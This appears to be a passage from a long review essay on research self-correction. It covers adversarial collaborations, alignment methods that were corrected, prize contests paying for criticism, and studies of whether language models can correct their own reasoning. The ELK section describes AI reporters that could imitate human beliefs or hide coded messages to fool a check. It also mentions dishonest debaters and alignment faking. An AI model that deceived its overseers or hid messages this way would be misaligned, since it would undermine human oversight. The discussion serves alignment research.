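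Outsiders also have limited power to get a flawed paper corrected or to stop others from citing it. *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing* cites an analysis of more than 17,000 publications that readers had commented on at PubPeer, a website for discussing published papers. The comments led to corrections for only 21.5% of these publications, though some of the comments were presumably mistaken. According to *Self-correction in science*, a retraction cuts a paper's citations by more than half, whereas a failed replication seems to have a much weaker effect, if any. Only the authors or the journal can retract a paper.

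Neither role can replace the other, but outsiders can make up for what they lack more easily than proponents can. Proponents can share their data, code and failed runs, which gives critics most of the knowledge they need. There is no similar way to make proponents indifferent to the result. A field that had to choose would probably do better with well-informed outsiders than with well-meaning proponents, but it would still need the proponents to remember what they had tried and to admit when they were wrong.

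### Agreeing on the test beforehand

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a study together. As *Bioethics and the value of disagreement* describes it, they identify exactly what they disagree about, agree on what evidence would settle it, gather that evidence and publish the results jointly, whichever side they support. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman pioneered the approach out of frustration with debates in which scholars cited only the evidence that suited them. The aim is to combine a proponent's knowledge and a critic's motives in one team.

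One large adversarial collaboration tested two theories of consciousness. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, with the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, playing a central part. Integrated information theory equates consciousness with a network's ability to influence itself, and locates it mainly towards the back of the brain. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues published the plan two years before the results, in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (2023). Leading supporters of both theories were among the authors, and both sides had agreed on what would count as a pass or a fail.

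In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025), researchers with no stake in either theory recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at pictures of faces, objects and letters. Workspace theory predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when a picture disappeared, but this was mostly missing. The same region had responded strongly when the pictures appeared, so weak recordings are unlikely to explain the result. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as a picture was in view, but they did not.

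Each theory got other predictions right, and Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner. Their paper let each camp present its own interpretation, and *Beyond Cortical Signatures* notes that workspace supporters have also published their own reading of the data. Even so, both theories failed a test that their leading supporters had accepted in advance, and it is hard to get that result through criticism alone.

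Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, contacted 87 researchers from 18 adversarial collaborations and heard back from 29. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and the rest said it was complicated. Nobody thought the results had favoured the other side, and five complained that their opponents had not changed their minds enough. An arbiter of several projects said that both sides "were perhaps exaggerating beforehand". Most respondents thought the work was better than their other research, and 27 of the 29 would do it again. But the survey covered only projects that had finished or nearly finished, so it missed anyone who had given up.

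Adversarial collaborations are also rare. *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory* explains that both sides have to want one, and that one or two experiments won't resolve a ten-year debate. Opponents can also agree on every prediction and still disagree about how to weigh the results together. The consortium behind *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot*, which is also testing theories of consciousness, has tried to fix this by choosing in advance a statistical method for weighing the evidence.

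The two sides in the dispute over distributed alignment search could have chosen a measure beforehand in the same way, though that would not have settled their deeper disagreement about unused pathways.

### The alignment cases side by side

The delays below run from a claim's publication, or a programme's start, to the public correction, unless the table gives another starting point.

| Method | Who found the fault | Delay | Trigger | What the proponents conceded |
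|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs at Google DeepMind | The team, partly relying on outside work | 8 months from its JumpReLU design | Linear probes did better | Lower priority, later "significant tactical errors" |
| AI debate | An original author and a colleague | 2 years | Dishonest debaters kept finding ways to win | The original hope was too optimistic |
| Prover-estimator theorem | New readers, who became co-authors | Up to 13 months | A mistaken definition | The error, in a footnote |
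| Injury classifier | The team, after a reader's question | 4 months | Failures were easy to find | It had given a misleading impression |
| Ghost grads | The team | 1 month for the bug, 3 to drop the technique | Results got worse after a bug fix | The benefit had disappeared |
| Steering Gemini | The team | One model update | Prompting caught up | A sceptic had predicted better |
| MIRI's research programme | Its leaders | About 3 years | Slow progress | It had "largely failed" |
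| Contrast-consistent search | Outsiders | About 1 year | A proof and tests with irrelevant features | No retraction |
| Causal tracing as a guide to editing | Outsiders | 11 months | A comparison fact by fact | Nothing explicit |
| Distributed alignment search | Outsiders | Under 1 year | An effect in a module thought irrelevant | The effect is common, but not a fault |
| SAE interpretability scores | Outsiders | Just over 1 year | Similar scores on random networks | SAE researchers mostly accepted it |

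The outsiders all took about a year, while the teams that corrected themselves took between a few months and three years, though with so few cases the difference may be chance. The teams' record on conceding faults looks much better almost by definition, because a team that says nothing has not made a correction. Outsiders also contributed to three of the cases in the upper part of the table, so those three are not pure self-corrections.

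### Corrections that nobody made

A correction appears in a table like this only if a method has a fault, somebody finds it, and somebody publishes it. Suppose two laboratories each make 20 faulty claims and discover 10 of them. One publishes eight corrections and the other publishes one. A reader who counts corrections would conclude that the first laboratory does worse work, when it is only more candid. Statisticians call this a selection effect, because the way the visible cases were selected distorts what they seem to show.

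The selection also distorts the comparison between proponents and critics. A critic who finds a fault usually wants to publish it, while a proponent can simply stop using the method. If the 17% in Rohrer and colleagues' survey applied to alignment research, there would be about five private losses of confidence for every public one. This is only a rough guide, because the respondents volunteered after seeing the survey online, and people with a loss of confidence to report may have been more or less likely to answer.

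The average delay is probably too low as well. A fault in a 2023 method that nobody notices until 2030 would not be in the table yet, and adding it would raise the average. The table also leaves out any fault that a team found and kept to itself.

Journals can partly prevent researchers from quietly dropping disappointing results by using registered reports, which they accept based on their methods before anyone collects the data. Isch and colleagues recommend this format for adversarial collaborations. Much alignment research is instead published as blog posts and company reports, and the researchers usually know the results before they decide whether to write about them.

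## Prize contests that pay for criticism

Few outsiders will spend weeks checking someone else's work without pay, and those who do are often promoting a rival method. A prize contest gives other people a reason to check it. The sponsor publishes a claim or a problem, with enough background for a newcomer to get started, and pays for the best attacks on it.

The criticism a sponsor gets for its money depends on the contest's rules. The sponsor has to decide what entrants may criticize, who judges the entries, and whether to pay critics for being right or for persuading the sponsor. It must also decide what to do with a winning entry, since a prize doesn't commit anyone to acting on the criticism. Five schemes in and around AI safety have made these choices differently.

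| Scheme | Entries | Money | Judge | What earned payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prize on eliciting latent knowledge, early 2022 | 197 | $274,000 awarded | The sponsor | A proposal that only a new counterexample could break |
| Effective altruism criticism contest, 2022 | 341 | $120,000 awarded | A panel the organisers chose | The panel's votes |
| Future Fund Worldview Prize, September 2022 | No result | $15,000 to $1.5 million per prize on offer | The sponsor, with outside forecasters as a check | Mainly, moving the sponsor's probabilities |
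| Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest, 2023 | 135 | $225,000 awarded | Anonymous employees of the sponsor | Mainly, changing a judge's beliefs |
| AI 2027 bounties, from 2025 | No deadline | $100 per error, at least $250 for changing an important forecast | The forecast's authors | An error or a change of mind |

### A sponsor that answers back

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, wanted a way to train a model to report honestly what it knows. Its standard example is a camera pointed at a diamond. One AI, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show. Another, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal.

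ARC wants the reporter to be a direct translator, which answers from the predictor's information about what happened. But training might produce a human simulator, which predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. The two give the same answer whenever people can check it, but different answers when a thief has hacked the camera and taken the diamond.

According to *Prizes for ELK proposals* by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an entrant had to propose a training strategy that survived every counterexample ARC had published. Outsiders proposed methods and the sponsor tried to break them, which reversed the usual roles, although an entrant could also win money for a new counterexample. The sequence below combines several entries, which ARC grouped by approach in *ELK prize results*.

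1. Entrants noticed that a safe diamond and a hacked camera look identical on screen, so a human simulator answers the same way in both cases and a direct translator does not. They proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more.
2. ARC replied that a reporter could use the predictor's internal state like a roll of the dice, to pick any story that fits the video. Its answers would vary but have nothing to do with the truth.
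3. Entrants proposed rewarding useful answers instead. A second AI would use the answers for some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state, and the reporter would score well if they helped.
4. ARC replied that the reporter could pass the second AI a coded message through its choice of words, or through its answers to questions that people can't settle.
5. Entrants proposed stripping out the wording and requiring all the answers to be consistent with one another.
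6. ARC replied that the reporter could hide its code in facts that nothing else depends on, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. Entrants could simply ban questions about the moon, but whenever someone might have tampered with the camera, the video leaves many other facts open.

Payment depended on how far an entry got through these steps. Entries that failed at step 2 or step 4 earned at most an honourable mention worth $1,000, because ARC had already listed the reply in step 2 and thought the reply in step 4 required no real new assumption. Entries that reached step 6 won prizes, because ARC could defeat them only by assuming something new and pessimistic about the world.

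ARC gave 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. Nobody won the $50,000 it had offered for a sufficiently promising idea that it had not considered. Several entries contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to ARC, but most explored approaches it had already thought of. ARC admitted that its standards were inconsistent between the two halves of the contest, and said it had "no doubt made plenty of mistakes" that it didn't have time to correct.

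$274,000 would be a high price for new ideas alone, but ARC had also said that a major purpose was to help people understand the problem well enough to contribute. One winner, Vikrant Varma, later co-wrote the critique showing that some contrast-consistent search probes picked up Alice's opinions, much as ARC feared that a reporter would pick up people's beliefs. He might have written it without the contest.

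### What a movement paid to hear

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and its donors have funded much of the research on AI safety. *Announcing a contest EA Criticism and Red Teaming* (2022), a post on the movement's online forum, announced $100,000 in prizes for criticism of the movement. The organisers eventually awarded $120,000 to 31 entries, some by the same people.

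The largest award, $25,000, went to Alex Bates for two essays. He rebuilt the spreadsheet model that GiveWell, a charity evaluator, uses to compare charities, and argued that it neglected uncertainty. The judges admired the work but were not sure GiveWell's recommendations should change. Jennifer Lin won $20,000 for a review of a well-known report that forecasts advanced AI by comparing computers with brains and evolution. She questioned whether the AI designs of 2022 would scale up as the report assumed.

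The entry with the clearest practical effect won only $1,000. Joel McGuire, Samuel Dupret and Michael Plant argued that GiveWell had not properly accounted for how the benefits of deworming fade. GiveWell agreed that doing so would make deworming look less cost-effective, and said that making the change earlier would have redirected $2 million to $8 million in grants. The judges thought McGuire and his colleagues might have overstated how fast the benefits fade.

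Zvi Mowshowitz (2022), in *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest*, praised the organisers for paying for public criticism at all, but told readers to ask which kinds of criticism the announcement implied would not win. The judges gave him an honourable mention, although many disagreed with him and all had a conflict of interest. Michael Nielsen won $5,000 for an essay that described what he called "EA judo", in which a defender of effective altruism accepts a valid criticism, says that fixing the problem would make the movement more effective, and so treats the criticism as another argument for the movement.

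In one essay that won no prize, the author argued that relying on very rich donors, above all the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, gave the movement a reason to adopt views that suited those donors. One of the judges later listed the essay among the entries that deserved more attention. A reader commenting on the announcement of the winners asked why nobody had looked into where Bankman-Fried's wealth came from. His exchange, FTX, filed for bankruptcy within two months.

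The essay did not predict the collapse, and the judges may have had good reasons to prefer other entries. One judge had doubts about including it even in that later list, but thought the risk it described was important. Still, people inside a movement find it hard to judge criticism of its funder fairly.

Sweeping criticism may also have done badly for more innocent reasons. One judge suspected that entries attacking the movement's foundations made fewer practical recommendations because both tasks take a lot of work and few people have time for both. Another judge, who read 170 entries, found dozens of new points but said that most people made the same points as each other, some of which dated back to 2011.

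### Paying to be persuaded

Bankman-Fried's money was also behind the most ambitious of these contests. The Future Fund, part of his foundation, published its own probabilities about AI and offered prizes for analysis that changed them. One was a 15% chance of a permanent catastrophe from losing control of AI, assuming that somebody developed artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can replace human workers at any job) by 2070. Anyone whose analysis moved this estimate to 7% or 35% would win $500,000, and moving it below 3% or above 75% would earn $1.5 million.

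These terms are unusually precise, but an entrant could win only if the fund admitted that it had changed its mind and paid half a million dollars or more. The fund therefore arranged for an outside company to choose a second panel of superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting events. If they thought the fund had wrongly refused one of the largest prizes, it would pay the entrant at least $200,000. The fund could still have saved money by refusing a deserved prize, but the entrant would have received some payment.

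The terms also favoured disagreement. A researcher who studied the question carefully and concluded that 15% was about right could not win the largest prizes, though the fund offered $200,000 for a new standard reference on the subject, whatever its conclusion.

Nobody found out how well this would work. After FTX's bankruptcy, Nick Beckstead, who had left the Future Fund with the rest of its team, wrote that the fund was very unlikely to pay any prizes. Some researchers had already written their criticism by then. The essays on Alignment Forum's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* page include Katja Grace's arguments against the basic case for AI risk.

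Open Philanthropy, another large funder now called Coefficient Giving, gave these entrants another chance at a prize. In *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft (2022) promised a smaller contest that would accept work published since the Future Fund's announcement. Open Philanthropy (2023) based 67% of the score on how far an essay changed a judge's beliefs and the rest on how well it clarified the concepts. It kept the judges anonymous so that entrants could not tailor their essays to a particular judge's opinions.

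Before reading any entries, the judges estimated the chance of catastrophe, given AGI by 2070, at anywhere from about 5% to about 50%. An essay arguing for 20% could therefore raise some judges' estimates and lower others', and either change would count as persuasion. Entrants could also get some money early by selling investors a share of any winnings through Manifund's *AI Worldviews* (2023).

*Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) listed six winners in September 2023. Most of them argued that AI was less dangerous or further off than many people in the field believed. One of the two first prizes, each worth $50,000, went to economists who argued that financial markets were not pricing in transformative AI within 30 years. A second-place prize went to an essay giving a less than 1% chance that an AI would by default only pretend to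 share its developers' goals. Open Philanthropy was spending heavily on the opposite assumption, so the awards count against the idea that sponsors pay only people who agree with them.

It is less clear whether anyone changed their mind. Schukraft did not report that any judge had revised a probability estimate or that Open Philanthropy had changed a grant. He said the judges had liked some entries for arguing clearly for a conclusion the judges rejected. He also gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute, which had not entered the contest, for a forecasting tournament. He called the results the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's views on AI. Open Philanthropy had recommended $6.3 million in grants to the institute the previous December, none of it specifically for the tournament.

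Alex Bates won again in this contest, receiving $25,000 for an essay on uncertainty in forecasts of AI risk. The 2022 judges had noted that he described himself as a relative outsider to effective altruism, so the two contests found at least one capable critic from outside the movement.

### A forecast with a bounty on its errors

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. Its authors, at a small non-profit called the AI Futures Project, supported it with several forecasting models and said that hundreds of people had reviewed the text before publication. On the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, they offered the bounties in the table, plus $2,500 for a good alternative scenario.

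The most thorough critic, titotal, a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym, was not motivated by the money. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, titotal (2025) explained that he had meant to ignore the forecast and wait for it to fail, but it kept spreading. He spent his spare time going through the code for one of the models, which predicts when AI will be able to do an AI researcher's coding 30 times as fast and as cheaply as a person.

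The model starts from the time horizon, a measure developed by the research organisation METR. If an AI has an 80% time horizon of one hour, it succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The authors started at 15 minutes and assumed that the first doubling would take 4.5 months. They gave roughly 40% probability to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for n doublings is then

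4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months.

The doublings together never take more than 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite in less than four years, whatever its starting value. When a Reddit user tried a starting value of 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for the superhuman coder was still mid-2026.

As titotal acknowledged, an equation that eventually breaks down can still be a good approximation for a few years. But he complained that the authors had given little reason to choose this one. He fitted another curve to the same data about equally well, and it predicted a time horizon of a few months in 2030, while theirs predicted an infinite one. He also found that a graph the authors had used to publicise the forecast did not come from their model, and that one of their arguments for faster growth, if valid, supported slower growth instead.

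He made at least one mistake himself. He claimed the authors had left a parameter out of their write-up, then found it in a table, apologised and withdrew the word "falsehood". Even so, other readers had missed most of what he found. *The practical value of flawed models* reports that its author had experimented with the same code and set the chance of superexponential growth to about zero because it looked suspicious, but had not noticed how strange the curve was.

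Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the model, checked the critique for factual errors before it was published. He and Daniel Kokotajlo agreed in the comments that the graph was unrepresentative. They dropped the faulty argument and paid titotal $500, but maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility and that their model was the best available. At first they wrote that the critique would not significantly move their overall median date. Lifland later edited this to say that it plausibly would.

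He also acknowledged that the published forecast had no prominent warning that it relied on many intuitive guesses. He hesitated to add one in case it led readers to dismiss the model altogether, and admitted that this "might be motivated reasoning".

The later revisions are harder to trace to the critique. Lifland had put out a new version of the model, with median dates of 2029 and 2030, before titotal published. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released in December, put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the earlier model had. A significant reason was that the authors now expected AI to speed up AI research less before that point. These speed-ups were among the things titotal had criticised, in a section the authors said in June they had not had time to study closely. He may have influenced them, or they may have reached the same view independently.

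About three months later, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder had moved the other way, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that news articles about their revisions contained substantial errors. Anyone following only the headline date would struggle to tell which criticisms the authors had accepted.

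The new model still depends heavily on one disputed assumption, that growth accelerates. When a reader replaced this with steady exponential growth, the automated coder did not arrive until 2042. The same reader asked titotal to review the new version, but titotal was reluctant to go through it all again. The authors had paid $500 for a critique almost as long as their own write-up, and they could not count on getting another at that price.

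### Do sponsors pay only for criticism they already accept?

Sponsors sometimes paid for unwelcome arguments, as Open Philanthropy's winners show, but the clearest changes followed criticism of a published calculation. GiveWell had a spreadsheet and the AI Futures Project had code, so a critic could show what was wrong and other people could see whether the organization fixed it. Open Philanthropy's judges had only their own beliefs about AI, and people outside the panel could not tell how much those beliefs changed, though they may have changed a great deal.

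These two cases are weaker evidence for prizes than they look, because the money probably had little to do with either correction. A $1,000 prize split three ways is poor pay for rebuilding a charity's model, and titotal was writing out of exasperation. The larger prizes did more to attract entrants than to change sponsors' views. No organiser reported abandoning a main position because of an entry, though that may be too much to expect of an essay contest.

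Prizes for faults also pay nothing to people who check a model and find none. These people usually don't publish their checks, so readers can't tell a sound model from one that nobody has examined. ERROR, a programme that Malte Elson and colleagues at the University of Bern started in 2024, addresses this by hiring reviewers to look for mistakes in influential psychology papers. It pays them a fee whatever they find, plus a bonus that rises with the seriousness of the errors.

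The original authors have to agree to the review, and they receive a small payment for cooperating. Their cooperation gives the reviewers a better chance of seeing the data and code, which outside critics often lack. But a researcher who suspects a serious mistake in their own paper can refuse, whereas titotal did not need anyone's permission.

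## Whether a language model can correct its own reasoning

The easiest way to check an AI system's research is to ask the same system to review it. If this worked well, an automated researcher could correct its own methods without an outside critic, as Anthropic's team did with ghost grads.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, used the term "intrinsic self-correction" for a model revising its answer with no new information from outside. Test results, search results, error messages and comments from another model all count as outside feedback. A coding assistant that runs its program, gets an error message and fixes the bug seems to be correcting itself, but it is relying on outside feedback from the error message.

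### Early results and their weak baselines

Huang and colleagues had models answer questions, review their answers for problems, and then answer again. The models fixed some answers but spoiled more, so their scores fell. GPT-4's score on school maths problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after a second. GPT-3.5's score on a multiple-choice test of common sense fell from 75.8% to 38.1%.

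Huang and colleagues explained why earlier papers had reported large gains from self-correction. Some researchers had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, so it never replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Under this condition, GPT-3.5 scored 89.7% on the common-sense test. Another team had given its model fuller instructions at the review stage than at the start. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8%, then dropped to 75.1% after reviewing its work. A third team had several copies of a model debate each other. This improved the results, but a debate using nine answers scored 83.0%, while a majority vote over nine separate answers scored 88.2%.

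Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed the literature in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and found no reliable evidence that models could correct themselves on general tasks through prompting alone. Models could usually improve an answer when given good feedback but couldn't produce such feedback themselves.

The exceptions were tasks where checking is much easier than answering. A model that lists politicians born in New York can check each name separately, and a model that combines four numbers to make 24 can check the result with arithmetic. Kamoi and colleagues also found that self-correction worked with reliable outside tools, and after fine-tuning on large collections of example feedback, often more than 100,000 items.

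### The same error in two places

When a model leaves an error uncorrected, it may be unable to recognise the error, or it may have the ability but not use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) presents a way to distinguish the two cases.

1. Take a question and a wrong answer, such as that 1 + 1 is 3.
2. Insert the wrong answer into the model's own reply, as if the model had written it, and let the model continue.
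3. In a separate run, put the identical wrong answer in the user's message and let the model reply.
4. Compare how often the model reaches the right answer in each run.

The blind-spot rate is

1 − (share corrected in the model's own reply) / (share corrected in the user's message).

Suppose a model corrects 80 of 100 errors when they come from the user, but only 20 when the same errors are in its own reply. Its blind spot is 1 − 0.2/0.8, or 75%. The blind spot would be zero if the model corrected errors at the same rate in both cases.

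Tsui tested models on 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school maths solutions in which GPT-4.1 had planted a mistake, and 448 maths solutions containing real mistakes by language models. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models not specially trained to reason. Among closed models, it was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. On the trivial questions, Sonnet 4 corrected 99.7% of the errors in the user's message but 42.7% of the same errors in its own reply, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain the difference.

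Adding the word "Wait" after the error shrank the open models' blind spot by 89.3% on average. This suggests that the models already had much of the ability to correct their errors but weren't using it. However, every text in this comparison contained an error, so the figure doesn't show how often "Wait" would also lead a model to abandon a right answer, which was the main problem in Huang's experiments.

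The errors were also not the models' own. When Tsui took mistakes that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the test. The models could clearly catch those errors, but they may have been unable to catch the rest. An automated researcher reviewing its own draft is mostly looking for its own mistakes, so these low figures are probably a better guide than the 64.5%, which Tsui describes as a property of his controlled design.

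### Why models overlook errors in their own text

Tsui blames the training data. He counted words such as "Wait" and "However" in collections of examples that developers use to train chat models, and the typical example contained none. He also counted them in two large collections written by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The typical example contained 30 such words in one collection and 170 in the other.

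He then fine-tuned a small Llama model on 5,306 examples from one of those collections, nearly all of them about subjects other than maths. On the school maths problems, the model then corrected 36% of the errors in its own replies, up from 2%. Its blind-spot rate across all three datasets fell by 76%. Only a small part of that fall came from the model becoming somewhat worse at correcting the user's errors, which also lowers the rate.

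The cause also shows up in the model's activations. Tsui calculated the average difference between the model's activations when an error was in its own reply and when it was in the user's message, then subtracted this difference while the model was processing its own error. This raised the small Llama model's correction rate on school maths from 2% to 31%, while a random change of the same size had almost no effect. But an error in the user's message also comes before the model's reply begins, so, as Tsui acknowledges, his design cannot separate the effect of who wrote the error from the effect of where it appears.

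In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a wrong claim in a model's private reasoning and asked the model to audit its work. In some runs, they first repeated the claim word for word as a user message, tool output, or a stored memory. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, this raised the rate at which the model named and rejected the claim by 23 to 93 percentage points. For one large open model, the rate on arithmetic rose from 17% to 70% when the claim appeared as a memory. Repeating the claim inside the model's reasoning added only about seven points, so repetition alone does not explain the effect.

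They concluded that training teaches models to respond to messages from outside, but not to treat statements in their own reasoning as open to dispute. Each combination had only 30 problems, all chosen because the model had let the error pass before the audit, so the exact effect sizes are uncertain.

The models' final answers hardly changed, because the models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the wrong claim. This is harmless in a maths test, but in research it leaves the false claim in the record for others to build on.

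Petrova and Vejsiu (2026) proposed a more ambitious explanation in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*. A model's internal state at each word depends on its state at the word before, so a disturbance can grow or fade as the text continues. They summarise this with ρ, the spectral radius of the operator that carries a disturbance from the start of a text to its end. According to their theory, a blind spot exists exactly when ρ is at least 1, because the model's error then shapes everything that follows. A word such as "Wait" helps if its relative effect on the internal state exceeds (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ).

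The idea is reasonable, but the paper gives little reason to believe it. It explains the success of "Wait" using ρ = 0.95, but under its own theorem there is no blind spot to remove at that value. In the proof of the threshold, the derivation shows that the effect must be below it, but the stated conclusion is that the effect must be above it. The paper also gives an average blind spot of 64.5% for four models whose separate figures average about 36%. Tsui's account is better supported, since changing the training data changed the behaviour.

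### Training a model to correct itself

If the habit comes from training, developers should be able to train a better one. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried this in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Their starting model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, solved 52.6% of a set of competition maths problems on the first attempt, but only 41.4% after they prompted it to look for mistakes and try again.

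Fine-tuning the model on examples of successful corrections barely helped. The examples contained mistakes the model made before fine-tuning, and it made different ones afterward. Models trained this way also tended to give their best answer first and then leave it unchanged, which scores well in training but doesn't teach them to correct mistakes.

Their method, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning in two stages to avoid both problems. The first stage rewards the second answer while holding the first close to what the original model would have written, so the model can earn more only by revising. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the second:

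bonus = α(r₂ − r₁),

where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive constant. Fixing an answer earns α, spoiling one costs α, and leaving its correctness unchanged earns nothing extra.

After SCoRe training, the model scored 60.0% on maths problems at the first attempt and 64.4% at the second, a gain of 4.4 percentage points. Before the training, a second attempt had lowered its score by 11.2 points. Almost all of this 15.6-point improvement (14.4 points) came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The share of problems the model fixed rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%. That share rose more in programming, where a related model fixed 15.2% of problems on the second attempt, up from 7.9%.

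Later methods often train models on the separate steps of a solution. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that inserts wrong steps into correct solutions and trains the model to find and fix them. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training a model only to judge its own answers also improves the answers it gives.

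In *To Mix or To Merge* (2026), models that became better at a task also became better at judging their own final answers, but could become worse at checking the full reasoning behind them. The model trained on multi-step tasks that used tools checked reasoning much better than models trained on a single subject. Research requires checking the full reasoning, because a plausible conclusion can rest on a bad experiment.

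A proponent also has to decide whether a critic is right. In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) had 17 challengers, most of them other language models, dispute a model's answers to 327 questions. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, kept its right answer against a wrong challenge 53.3% of the time. When the model was wrong and the challenger was right, it ended with the right answer 84.1% of the time. For Gemma-2 9B, the figures were 25.1% and 93.2%. A model that gives way to nearly every challenger will accept most valid corrections without judging whether they are right. Training with SCoRe improved the models' first answers but didn't make them much better at keeping right ones when challenged.

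Abbasloo and Cheng trained the models to argue against their own answers, judge whether the argument was sound, and then answer again. The reward penalised giving up a right answer and refusing a valid correction equally. Against 11 leading models, the trained models gave up right answers less often than models with ordinary training, by 25 percentage points for Qwen and 36 for Gemma. Abbasloo and Cheng were promoting a rival to SCoRe, which was designed for a model reviewing its work alone, so the comparison somewhat favours their method. Like SCoRe, their method needs training questions with known answers, which are scarce for the alignment problems that are hardest to check.

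### What current models can correct

Models no longer generally get worse when they review their own answers. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five recent models without outside feedback and found that, on average, self-review helped on every benchmark. The size of the benefit depended heavily on the task, as the results for two of the models show.

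| Task | Claude Haiku 4.5, before and after review | Gemini Pro, before and after review |
|---|---|---|
| Making a logical formula true | 75.6% → 93.6% | 97.0% → 100% |
| Hard reasoning puzzles, multiple choice | 35.0% → 34.5% | 84.0% → 85.1% |
| Expert-level exam questions | 11.0% → 13.5% | 34.2% → 35.4% |
| Codenames, a word game (points) | 0.99 → 0.89 | 1.89 → 2.07 |

In the first task, the model has to assign true or false to each variable in a formula. Finding a solution is hard, but checking one only requires substituting the values. A review removed about two-thirds of the errors on average across the five models. On the exam questions, Gemini corrected 10.6% of its answers but made 9.3% wrong, so the new errors cancelled most of the gain.

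Stav and colleagues also had two language models rate how easy it was to check answers to different kinds of reasoning puzzle. Self-correction tended to help more on puzzles rated easier to check, with a correlation of 0.65. It helped little or not at all on puzzles that were hard to check and needed little reasoning, such as recommending a film.

Codenames has no single right answer. A player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words and away from others. On review, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue about 99% of the time and did worse as a result, but the other four models improved. Self-review without a clear test therefore seems unreliable but not useless. The study did not compare self-review with a majority vote over several answers, the baseline that had outperformed debate in 2023, so even the gains may not justify the extra computation.

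In alignment research, a model can check whether a number in its report matches the number in its results, but it has no comparable check for whether a baseline was strong enough or whether a probing test was fair to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Human proponents have struggled with those questions too.

The evidence on reasoning models looks contradictory at first. Tsui found that their blind spot was close to zero or negative, and in a small test for *The Self-Correction Illusion*, DeepSeek-R1 rejected the planted claim every time. But in *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied how eight open reasoning models reflected on maths problems after reaching a first answer. More than 90% of this reflection only confirmed the first answer, and for most models less than 2% corrected a wrong one. The reflection took up 17% to 48% of the text but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to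 3.5 percentage points. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1's checks after answering fixed five answers, all by changing the formatting, while another model, QwQ, fixed none and made three correct answers wrong.

These results are consistent if reasoning models correct many of their mistakes before they reach a first answer, because Kang and colleagues would not have counted those corrections. Training on text with more reflection improved two smaller models mostly by improving their first answers, which supports this. If this explanation is right, the remaining errors are the ones a model is least able to detect. This matters for research because a model has already settled on its answer by the time it writes up a finding.

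A model can criticise its own mistakes frankly and still have poor judgement. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six leading models had to identify a teenager's writing, then learned the correct answer and explained their reasoning. DeepSeek V4 was the most self-critical, using words such as "stereotyped" in 68 of its 114 explanations. It also had the lowest accuracy and the highest confidence of the six when it didn't know the answer. The sessions were separate, however, so it had no chance to apply its self-criticism.

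## Whether a model judges its own work fairly, and whether another model is independent

A reviewer of research has to find mistakes and also judge how good the work is, often by comparing it with other work. Developers increasingly use language models to make such judgments. The models score answers, choose training examples and approve changes to code, and sometimes a model judges its own work.

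A judge has self-preference bias if it rates its own output higher than output of the same quality from others. The comparison with others matters because some judges are lenient with everybody. Quality is much harder to account for than leniency, since a strong model may prefer its own answers simply because they are better.

### Separating bias from quality

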